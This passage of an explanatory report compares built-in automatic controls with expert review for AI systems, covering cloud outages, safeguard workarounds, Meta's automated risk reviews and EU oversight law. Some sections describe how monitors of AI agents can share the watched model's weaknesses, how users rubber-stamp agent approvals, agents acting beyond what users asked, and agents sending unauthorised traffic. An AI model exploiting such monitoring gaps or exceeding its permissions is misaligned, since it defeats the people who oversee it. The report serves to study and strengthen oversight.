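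Out-Law reports that 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes and 1.5% of emergency ones. Emergency changes probably get less scrutiny beforehand, yet they failed no more often than changes overall. The regulator thought people might be more alert to the risks in an emergency. Major changes are more complex, so their higher failure rate does not show that the boards did harm.

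This evidence weakens the case for sending every AI system to a central board, but doesn't show that built-in controls would do better. DORA still recommends a human reviewer. Another weakness is that Google produced all the main software evidence for built-in controls and now publishes DORA too. Google has unusually uniform tools and many engineers, so a firm with three reviewers may not get the same results.

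### Results from AI systems

There is very little evidence of this kind about AI. Most research on built-in controls for AI consists of designs and prototypes, and the tests mainly use invented cases.

The most useful study would count harmful incidents in similar AI systems with and without an enforced control. None of the AI research discussed so far does this. None of it compares similar systems with and without expert review either, so the lack of evidence about controls is no reason to prefer reviewers.

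A firm could produce some of this evidence itself. Google first ran its gate for Borg without letting it block anything. If the example firm tested its refund rule the same way, it could also count how many of the refunds the rule would have held turned out to be wrong.

For rarer harms, the firm could add a new control to 60 of its 120 systems, chosen at random, and add it to the rest later. If each system without the control has a serious incident every two years on average, and the control halves that rate, the firm would need a little over a year and a half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few firms have 120 systems similar enough for this to work well, but a large vendor with thousands of customers could run such a test quickly.

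### Do AI harms resemble the successful cases?

The controls on trains and in programming tools worked partly because engineers could define the fault exactly, by whether a train had passed the signal or a piece of text carried the safe mark. The controls also reached nearly all the places that mattered. TPWS covers only about 40% of the network, but if it cut the risk by 60%, that part must have carried at least 60% of the risk. At Google, the safe way of writing code was often the easier one, so programmers had little reason to avoid it.

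AI harms vary a great deal in how far they share these features. The table gives a rough assessment for the example firm.

| Harm | Can the firm define it exactly? | Can a control reach every case? | Is the safe way also the easy one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays a refund over £200 without approval | Yes | Yes, if all payments use one service | Mostly, since small refunds need no approval |
| Team launches an unapproved model | Yes | Only on the firm's own infrastructure | Yes, if approved models are ready to use |
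| Agent emails personal data to an outsider | Partly, because it can reword the data | Yes, for the firm's own email | Not always, because some emails are legitimate |
| Agent misstates a customer's legal rights | No | The control can see every answer but may not recognise the false ones | No, because checking slows every answer |
| Lending model treats applicants unfairly | No, because people disagree about fairness | The control can see every decision but not its fairness | No |

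The refund and the unapproved model are quite similar to the successful cases, so the firm can reasonably expect built-in controls to work well for them. The most likely weakness is that the controls won't cover every system. If employees use an AI product on their own accounts, the firm's register and gates will not cover it. Google had a similar gap, and the components it exempted kept some of their old flaws.

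A firm can partly control how easy the safe option is. Lees and Chuvakin recommend that one central team control how software goes live, so that its rules automatically cover new projects, and supply ready-made tools and templates. If an approved model takes ten minutes to set up and an unapproved one takes a week of arguing, most teams will choose the approved one without thinking about safety.

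When the firm can't define a harm, an automatic check can only estimate whether it has occurred. Suppose the customer-service agent gives 1,000 answers a day, ten of which misstate the customer's rights. A check that catches 90% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag nine false answers and about 50 good ones. The check would be useful, but an employee would have to read about 59 answers a day to find the nine false ones, and the tenth would still reach a customer.

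Google's database tool suggests a way round this. It lets programmers build queries only from trusted pieces, so it doesn't need to recognise dangerous ones. The example firm could similarly have a lawyer write 50 short passages on refunds, guarantees and cancellations, and let the agent answer legal questions only by choosing one of them. The agent could no longer invent legal rights, but it could still choose the wrong passage. It would also have to send any question the lawyer had not foreseen to an employee.

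## How do built-in controls fail?

A faulty shared rule can affect every AI system that relies on it, whereas a reviewer who misses a fault usually affects only one. A firm that moves its checks into infrastructure may therefore have fewer failures on average but a small chance of a much bigger one. People also weaken built-in controls by disabling them, approving requests without reading them and granting exceptions that never expire.

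### Many small failures or one large one

Suppose each of the example firm's 120 systems develops one new fault a month, which a check should catch. If reviewers check by hand and each check independently misses its fault 5% of the time, an average of six faults slip through each month. If one shared rule does all the checking and fails in 1% of months, the average is only 1.2, but when the rule fails, all 120 faults slip through in the same month.

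| | Separate manual checks | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average faults missed per month | 6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of missing none | 0.2% | 99% |
| Chance of missing more than 12 | 0.7% | 1% |
| Chance of missing all 120 | practically zero | 1% |

If each missed fault costs £10,000, manual checking costs £60,000 a month on average and the rule costs £12,000. The rule is better for a firm that can pay the bill in any single month. But a single bill for £1.2 million might bankrupt a firm that could have paid £60,000 every month, and the people who repair six systems in a month can't repair 120.

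The shared rule also gives little warning, since it has a 70% chance of running for three years without a failure.

### Reviewers share weaknesses too

The comparison above is biased against the rule because it assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Three people who trained together and use the same checklist tend to overlook the same things. A common-cause failure, in which many safeguards fail at once because they share one faulty part, can happen to people as well as machines.

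Reliability engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model. Let *q* be the chance that a single check fails. The model assumes that a fraction *β* of failures have a shared cause that defeats every check together, and that the rest are independent. If *n* checks examine the same system, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 5% and the checks are independent, two checks both fail 0.25% of the time and three all fail 0.0125% of the time. If *β* is 10%, those figures rise to 0.70% and 0.51%. The third check then adds little, because no number of similar checks can bring the risk below *βq*, or 0.5%. The firm would gain more by making the second check different from the first.

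When the model is applied to the whole portfolio, if 20% of reviewers' misses have a shared cause, the chance that they miss all 120 faults in a month is 1%, the same as for the shared rule. They would also miss about five faults in an ordinary month. The case against the shared rule therefore depends on *β* being well below 20% for people, and nobody seems to have measured it for reviewers of AI systems. Experts disagree too often for *β* to be near 100%, but 20% seems plausible.

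*β* could be high for AI monitors as well. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a European Commission forum, argues that a monitor built on the same model as the system it watches shares that system's vulnerabilities. It gives no measurements, but the concern is reasonable. A monitor from another vendor would probably lower *β*, though the firm would have to pay for it and settle the disagreements.

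### A policy check that stopped Google Cloud

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud's Service Control crashed around the world. This service checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces.

On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check. It released the code region by region, as a careful operator should. But the faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none arrived during the release, so the code appeared to work in every region.

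Two weeks later, somebody inserted a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, because quotas apply globally. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region. Requests that needed its approval failed.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built an emergency switch for this check, and finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes of the start of the outage. But in one large region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI and Shopify among the companies affected.

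A quota check mainly stops customers from using more than their share. Such overuse does much less harm than a worldwide outage, so in this case the control was more dangerous than the problem it guarded against.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. Website owners use the scores to decide which bots to block. Cloudflare (2025) describes how this control brought down much of its network on 18 November 2025.

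At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database to control access more precisely. A query that listed the traits used by the scoring model then began to return duplicates, because its author had assumed it would read only one set of tables. The resulting file doubled in size. The software that handles visitors' requests had reserved memory for 200 traits, far more than the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

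Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. Engineers were still gradually updating the database, so good files alternated with bad ones, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, coincidentally went down too. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

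An older version of the software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away large numbers of real people. An error like this can be harder to notice than a crash because everything still appears to be working.

Google and Cloudflare each introduced only part of a change gradually. Google released its code in stages but copied the policy everywhere at once, and Cloudflare updated its database in stages but sent the resulting file to every machine at once. A firm has the same gap if it tests its software carefully but lets anyone edit the rules in a live system.

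We can't estimate a failure rate for built-in controls from these two outages, because nobody reports the days when the checks worked. Cloudflare called November's outage its worst since 2019, which suggests that failures on that scale are rare. But it had another outage 17 days later, which Cloudflare (2025) estimates affected customers accounting for 28% of its web traffic, for about 25 minutes. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*, engineers were rolling out a security fix that caused errors in an internal testing tool. They turned the tool off everywhere with an emergency switch, which set off the outage. Using an emergency switch changes every system suddenly, and people seldom get to practise it.

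### Releasing a rule in stages

The example firm can limit the damage by giving a new rule to six systems before the other 114. If a fault would always show up in those six, the worst case drops from 120 failures to six, and the average drops from 1.2 failures a month to 0.06. If a fault would show up only 70% of the time, the average is 0.4 failures a month, and there is a 0.3% chance each month that all 120 systems fail.

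Whether the firm finds a fault depends heavily on which six systems it chooses. Suppose the fault appears only when a system handles foreign currency, and five of the 120 systems do. Six systems chosen at random would include at least one of those five only 23% of the time. The firm should pick a varied group and give it unusual data, including blanks. Choosing the six least important systems may only delay the discovery, even though it feels safer.

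Staged release takes time, and the delay can do harm. Cloudflare sent out its file quickly because the people who run bots change tactics quickly, so each hour of delay leaves websites less protected. After the outages, it still decided to release most settings gradually. In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had built a tool to do this, which automatically checks the network's health and reverses bad changes. The method had already existed for software, but teams applied it to settings inconsistently because doing so took each of them so much effort. The whole safety programme took more than half a year.

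The programme caused an outage of its own. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, by two Cloudflare employees (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), describes an attempt to automate the removal of customers' internet addresses on request, which staff had done by hand. The new program queried a database for the addresses awaiting deletion but left a value blank, so the database returned every address and the program started deleting them all. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, by which time it had withdrawn 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks of addresses concerned.

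A person removing addresses by hand would probably have removed only one customer's by mistake, or noticed that the list was far too long. But the program worked through the list gradually, which left time to save three-quarters of it. Cloudflare plans to add an automatic stop for deletions that are unusually fast or widespread. The stop will sometimes interrupt large changes that people intended.

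Cloudflare had tested the deletion feature by following the steps a customer would take, but nobody had tested what happened when a program acted without a customer's request. People who write a rule tend to test the cases they had in mind when they wrote it. The example firm could ask someone else to write the tests from the original duty, without looking at the rule. This might double the work of introducing a rule, so it makes most sense for rules that many systems share.

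### When the check itself breaks

Somebody has to decide in advance what happens to requests when a check stops working. A check that fails open lets requests through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks them. After its outage, Google promised to redesign Service Control to fail open.

The example firm's refund check should fail closed. Suppose the check breaks for two hours, and the agent receives 400 requests spread evenly over the day. If the check fails closed, about 33 customers wait up to two hours for their money. If it fails open, the agent pays all 33, including one or two refunds above the £200 limit that an employee should have seen. The delay does little harm, but money is hard to get back once it is paid. A check on whether the agent's answers follow the house style should fail open, because a clumsy answer is more useful to a customer than no answer.

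The choice is harder when failing open and failing closed could both do serious harm. A fraud check on emergency payments could leave people without money for food if it fails closed, and could let thieves empty the account if it fails open. The firm might let small payments through and stop large ones when the check fails, but it would have to build and test that arrangement beforehand.

Cloudflare now tries a third option first, which is to keep using the last file that worked if its software can't read a new one. The software fails open or closed only if no such file is available. For the bot scores, Cloudflare chose to fail open. An old file is usually good enough, but if the example firm removed a vendor's model from its approved list this morning, a control still using yesterday's list would let teams launch it.

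Staff also need a way to reach a broken control. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products, so a network-wide outage can lock out the engineers who should fix it. Only a handful of people had emergency access. Cloudflare has since built backup routes into 18 important services and practised using them with more than 200 staff. These routes bypass the ordinary checks, so a firm that copies the idea has to keep a close record of who uses them.

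### Workarounds

A factory guard that stops a metal press does nothing once somebody has disabled its switch. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers. The 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated on average that workers had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and permanently on 10%.

These estimates come from people who chose to answer, so the true figure could be quite different. An earlier German study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), questioned about 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines. DGUV reports that it found bypassing on at least 37% of stationary machines. The problem may have shrunk since then, as 57% of the later respondents believed, but the surveys differ too much to be sure.

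The reasons workers defeat safeguards are more useful to a firm than the totals. Respondents most often named troubleshooting, followed by setting up and repairing machines, when workers need to see moving parts up close. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German safety standards body, explains that many machines offer no safe way to do these jobs. In the later survey, 45% of respondents said that workers often or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

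Strict management seems to help, but guards were often disabled even where managers did not tolerate it. Respondents in those workplaces estimated that 22.9% of machines were affected, compared with 33% among respondents whose managers tolerated the practice.

Hospitals have a similar problem with software. In many, a nurse scans barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine, and a computer warns of a mismatch. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five hospitals by watching and interviewing nurses, attending meetings and analysing computer logs. Nurses overrode the control for 10.3% of medicines.

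Koppel and colleagues found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 kinds of cause. The causes included torn or soaked labels, flat batteries, and computer carts that did not fit into patients' rooms. As workarounds, staff stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts and door frames, or wore them on their belts. Scanning such a copy creates a log entry that looks correct, so the 10.3% figure leaves out some of the most dangerous cases.

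Researchers who watched nurses directly found far more workarounds. In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) report workarounds in 66% of cases, and more medication errors in those cases. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a follow-up using the same observations, reports them in 62.7% of 5,793 cases. The hospitals and definitions differ from those of Koppel and colleagues, so workarounds missing from the logs don't explain the whole gap. Busy wards may also produce both workarounds and errors without either causing the other.

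A control can still prevent most errors even if people often work around it. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* cites studies in which barcode scanning cut medication errors by 65% to 86%, although Koppel and colleagues thought in 2008 that nobody had clearly demonstrated such benefits.

The best remedy is usually to remove the reason for the workaround. If the example firm's developers bypass the release gate because they need to experiment with unapproved models, the firm could give them a separate area where the gate does not apply and the customer data is invented. This area costs money to run, and someone has to make sure no real customers end up in it.

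### Approval fatigue

Some built-in controls pause an AI system until a person agrees, which works only if the person reads the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

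As with approval boards, a high acceptance rate proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, testers saw a clearly dangerous command on screen in place of one request, though the command would never run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Even if real users were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

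Anthropic's remedy is an automatic check that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that it allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. If the two kinds of check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Commands that the automatic check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, which is the sort of overlap that the beta-factor model describes.

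Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is close to the comparison that other research on AI controls lacks, but users were not assigned to the two groups at random, a model graded the harm, and Anthropic sells the product.

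In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automatic check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A firm can also ask people for approval less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. These figures don't directly measure attention, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, but they show that the same users are willing to refuse. However, actions within an approved plan go ahead without further review.

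### Drift into exceptions and settings

The pressures that Rasmussen described, towards cheaper and easier work, persist when software enforces a rule. People may follow the procedure perfectly while gradually changing its settings. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for commands, many of them broad enough to cover almost anything. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off.

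Each user may have had a good reason, just as each nurse with a torn label did. Barkett and colleagues note that deviance can spread through rule-following. An approved exception is a clear example because its paperwork is in order.

Suppose the example firm grants four exceptions to its release gate each month. Without expiry dates, 96 would be in force after two years. If each lasts three months, only 12 are in force at a time. But if managers renew three out of four at each expiry, the average exception lasts a year and the number in force settles at 48. Expiry dates limit the number of exceptions only if somebody is willing to refuse renewals, which may mean stopping a system that customers depend on.

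If half the teams need an exception to a rule, the rule is probably wrong, and the firm would do better to rewrite it than to process the exception forms faster.

### Systems and changes that the rules miss

Extending a control to more systems often prevents more breaches than making it more reliable. If breaches are spread evenly across systems, a control that stops 99% of breaches but reaches only 80% of systems stops 79% of all breaches. Raising its success rate to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point, while raising its coverage to 95% would add about 15. Even leading developers have such gaps in coverage. In 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, after an outside test found that it had not covered them.

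To find AI systems missing from its register, a firm needs a second list from another source, such as the finance department's invoices from AI vendors. Suppose the register holds 120 systems and the invoices show 50 systems, 40 of which are on the register. The register then covers roughly 80% of the firm's systems, so the firm probably has about 150. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If systems bought on an employee's own card are missing from both, the true number is higher.

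Rules also go out of date, even when they still run correctly. The example firm wrote its £200 limit when the customer-service agent could issue only refunds and vouchers. If a developer later lets the agent send replacement goods, it could post a £900 television without breaking the rule. The firm could require a review of the rules whenever an agent gains a new tool, and also once a year. With 60 rules at two hours each, the annual review would take 120 hours, or 40% of one month's reviewing time.

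Cloudflare has turned its engineers' lessons into a shared set of coding rules, which AI reviewers apply to every change. The company believes these rules would have prevented the November and December outages. They probably would have, but the engineers wrote them knowing what had gone wrong. The February outage began with a different mistake, so the better test is whether the rules catch faults nobody has seen before.

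Controls that rely on questionnaires can also fail because teams choose how to interpret the questions. For example, a release gate might require expert review for any system that its team says "makes decisions about individuals". A team that wants to avoid the wait can answer no without lying, by deciding that its system only "supports" decisions. The system then skips expert review even though the gate has worked as designed.

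The firm can replace some questions with facts already recorded in its infrastructure, such as whether the system can write to customers' accounts. For the rest, an expert could check a random sample of the convenient answers. If 100 systems have answered no and ten of those answers are wrong, a full review of ten randomly chosen systems has a 67% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. The review would take 50 hours, a sixth of the reviewers' monthly hours. Teams might answer more carefully once they knew that somebody might check.

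## Which decisions still need expert judgement?

In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began moving most of its product risk reviews to a questionnaire that gives an automatic answer. It runs tens of thousands of reviews a year, so it has the example firm's problem on a far larger scale. Meta and its critics agree that people should still decide some cases, but disagree about which ones and who should choose them.

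### Meta's risk review

In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that internal documents showed Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments of new features. Until then, staff had done these reviews almost entirely by hand, looking for risks such as harm to children or to users' privacy, and a feature could not go out to billions of people without their approval. Under the new process, a product team answers questions about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements.

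Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that staff had worked out which parts of their decisions they could write down in advance, so that software could apply them "rather than having people remember to do things". This is the basic argument for built-in controls. Both accounts could be true, because when software applies a rule that people wrote, people have made the decision but nobody has looked at the individual case.

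Allyn and Bond report that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Sherman confirmed that the process would start with areas including AI governance and youth protection. These are odd examples of low-risk areas, but a sensitive area can still contain routine decisions, such as whether a new feature for teenagers uses the standard privacy settings.

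A more serious objection is that product teams decide whether to ask for a human review. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to make privacy a priority. Sherman says that any issue the automated rules don't address also goes to people, but this helps only if the team's answers reveal the issue. A team has to recognise that its project is unusual before it asks for an expert, even though recognising unusual projects is a large part of the expert's job.

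Writing for the campaign group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that AI can't identify new risks at all, because it only repeats patterns from past assessments. An AI trained on Meta's past approvals would approve similar products. This is a fair warning about training data, but it applies less to rules that people have written. The general claim is also too strong. Claude, for example, found faults in how Anthropic had graded its own tests. *TASTE* provides better evidence for a narrower worry, as AI models did much worse than experts at judging research proposals. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji are more persuasive when they say that a reviewer must understand the society a product enters. Facebook once let advertisers choose which racial groups saw housing adverts, and the software that allowed this could have passed every technical test.

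### What Meta has not published

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) doesn't give the number of jobs cut, but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports more than 100. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, told staff that Meta needed fewer roles because of automation.

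Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, describes the programme the following March. AI fills in forms, finds the relevant legal requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. It usually does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact cases. Protti does not say whether they check every case or only some. He writes that "the results are clear" but gives no results. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* reports more than $8 billion invested since 2019 and over 3,000 people working mainly on privacy, which measure effort rather than results.

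To judge the change, outsiders would need to know how many serious problems reached users per thousand launches before and after it, and how often auditors overturned an automatic decision. They would also need the error rate of the old manual reviews, because without it critics can't show that the old process was better. Several of the scandals that Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji list, including Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, happened long before the automation.

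Meta told NPR that it audits the automatic decisions, but rare mistakes are hard to find this way. Suppose Meta makes 30,000 decisions a year, automates 27,000 of them, and wrongly clears one in a thousand of those, making 27 serious mistakes. If auditors examine a random 1% of the automatic decisions, they have a 24% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. For a 95% chance, they would have to examine about 2,800 decisions, nearly as many as the 3,000 that people still review.

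A better test would send a few hundred random proposals to both the software and human reviewers, without showing either the other's answers. Experts often disagree, so a second group of reviewers should judge the same proposals. The software should not have to agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other. Meta may also be able to compare its reviews across regions. According to Allyn and Bond, it said internally that its Irish headquarters would keep making decisions about products in the European Union. If those reviews remained more manual, Meta could compare their results with those elsewhere, allowing for the different laws.

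### What rules leave out

A rule covers the situations its author imagined. Suppose customers start using AI assistants, and one asks the example firm's refund agent for money a thousand times, changing the wording slightly until a version works. Each request looks ordinary and is for less than £200. An experienced employee reading a page of them would see that the agent was no longer dealing with people and that the firm needed a different rule.

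Rules also can't resolve a conflict between values until someone has decided how to weigh them. Suppose a woman asks the customer-service agent to close her late father's account and tell her what he owed. Helping her quickly is kind, but a thief could make the same request. The firm has to decide how much delay it will impose on grieving families to prevent fraud. It can then write most of the answer as a rule, for example that the agent may freeze an account at once but must reveal nothing until an employee has checked the death certificate. Later requests of this kind need much less judgement than the first.

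Expertise does not fully qualify anyone to make that choice. A privacy lawyer can explain the options and their risks, but has no special authority on how much kindness is worth. Meta faces the same difficulty with age checks, when they would protect children but require more personal data from everyone. These decisions should be made by someone who answers for the whole organisation, after listening to the experts and preferably to some of the people affected.

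Rules also miss weak signals, small oddities that break no rule but turn out to matter. Researchers have found that staff in high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants with few accidents, take such oddities seriously. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* describes one habit of these organisations as deference to expertise, which means that when something unusual happens, the person who knows most about it decides what to do, whatever their rank. *Who Can Say No* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that such organisations protect people who disagree and let staff interrupt routine work. Managers at Morton Thiokol did nearly the opposite before the Challenger launch, when they gave in to NASA's objections and reversed the recommendation of their own engineers, who knew the joint best.

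This research has the same weakness as the research on drift, but in reverse. Researchers picked organisations with good safety records and looked for what those organisations had in common. An organisation with the same habits and a bad accident would not have been in the sample.

### How one engineer found the xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included on most Linux computers. For years, a single volunteer maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements for about two years, won the volunteer's trust and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many servers through their remote login program.

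Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the XZ backdoor by accident. He was testing the speed of a database when he noticed that failed logins were using too much processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered some odd warnings from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, when the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

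No reviewer or automatic check had stopped the release. Jia Tan had even persuaded the people running an automatic testing service to turn off a feature that the backdoor relied on. Freund caught the backdoor, but the attacker had got in by winning one person's trust, so relying on individuals caused the problem as well as solving it. An alarm for logins that suddenly took twice as long would probably have caught this backdoor too, if anyone had thought to set one.

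Freund said that finding the XZ backdoor took a lot of coincidences, and nobody knows how many other backdoors are still in use because nobody happened to run a test that exposed them. If each skilled user of a program has a 1% chance of noticing such a fault, the chance that at least one of 100 users notices it is 63%. With only the example firm's three reviewers, the chance is 3%. Freund could also read XZ's code to find the cause, whereas a firm that rents an AI model usually can't look inside it.

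Staff also need to recognise when something they have noticed matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from their AI agents in May 2026, two months before an audit revealed how much it mattered. The example firm can't schedule a discovery like Freund's, but it can make one more likely by giving its reviewers some free time and its staff somewhere to report things that are merely strange. It can then turn each discovery into an automatic check, so that catching a similar problem doesn't depend on the same luck.

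### Power moves to the people who write the rules

When a firm builds a rule into its AI systems, someone still has to choose the wording, set the threshold, grant exceptions and decide when to stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it." The people who now make these decisions are fewer than the reviewers they replace, and each of their mistakes affects more cases.

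Suppose ten employees each handle 40 of the example firm's 400 daily refund requests, and one of them wrongly believes that the firm never refunds opened goods. If 5% of requests concern opened goods, that employee turns away two customers a day. If the person who writes the refund agent's rules has the same belief, the agent turns away 20. The employee's mistake is also easier to notice, because nine colleagues are paying the same refunds, and a customer who tries again will probably get a different answer. When the rule is wrong, everyone gets the same answer, so there is no inconsistency to reveal the mistake. Correcting it is much easier, though, because the firm changes one rule instead of retraining ten people.

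Under a shared rule, a manager who wants lenient reviews has to persuade the rule-writer only once, rather than a reviewer each time. Raising a limit from £200 to £300 also attracts less attention than overruling a named colleague, even though it may let through hundreds of payments that someone would have questioned. The firm could require a second expert to approve changes to important rules. That expert could first run last month's requests through the old and new versions and read the cases where the answers differ.

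People learn to write good rules by handling individual cases, and if software handles almost all of them, the next generation of rule-writers will have little experience to draw on. Reviewers could keep handling a random sample of routine cases in full. This takes up some of the time that automation was supposed to save, but the reviews also serve as an audit.

### Who may say no?

For Rosenbacke and colleagues, an organisation has control if an identifiable person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, and is accountable for failing to do so. Someone who can only recommend a delay does not meet this standard. The paper is mainly about the leading AI developers, but it applies the same criteria to any company that uses their systems.

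To meet its standard for an acceptable answer, the organisation should name the person who owns the decision, give the date when the arrangement began, and publish a number that others can check. It should also show that somebody has used or tested the power to stop, or admit that nobody has. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, because a high number of stops can reflect either vigilant supervision or careless earlier work.

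Rosenbacke and colleagues admire the way controllers launch a rocket. Each station reports in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. The silence at the end of the conference call before the Challenger launch suggests that people need more than the formal right to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this and borrow a second idea from Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it.

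The more people who can veto a release, the more often sound releases will be held up, a problem the paper barely discusses. If each of the example firm's three reviewers has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound release, they will hold up 14% of sound releases. Ten such reviewers would hold up 40%, and teams would soon look for ways to bypass them.

The firm could make it easier to raise a first objection by letting any reviewer hold a release for two days, after which a named senior manager would have to extend the hold or overrule it in writing. Suppose a two-day delay costs £5,000, a bad release costs £200,000, and two days are enough to find the fault. The reviewer should then object whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 2.5%. If two days would reveal the fault only half the time, the threshold is 5%. Either way, a reviewer who waits until they are fairly sure is waiting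 much too long. Objecting this early is hard in practice, because objections made at a 5% chance turn out to be unnecessary 19 times in 20, and colleagues will remember the unnecessary ones.

Another reason an AI agent needs a named person is that the agent keeps carrying out an instruction after whoever gave it has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give every agent an owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, so that the agent stops unless somebody renews it.

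None of this is based on experiments. The paper collects fifty older mechanisms, from juries to car recalls, and concedes that the theories it draws on do not establish that its proposals will work. Three of its four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review. One of the paper's examples shows how a power to stop can go unused. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest ones, and the bank collapsed in 2023. The example firm could at least hold a yearly drill in which a reviewer stops a harmless release without warning and somebody times the stop.

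### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign its oversight to "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This appears to rule out assigning oversight to a department or another AI system.

According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025), Article 14 requires a system to let the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the human tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to override its output or halt the system with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, the European Commission's *Article 14* generally forbids the user to act on a match until two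 people have separately confirmed it.

These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates apply to organisations that use these systems as well as those that supply them. Systems already in use by the relevant date are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies therefore have a reason to launch systems before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

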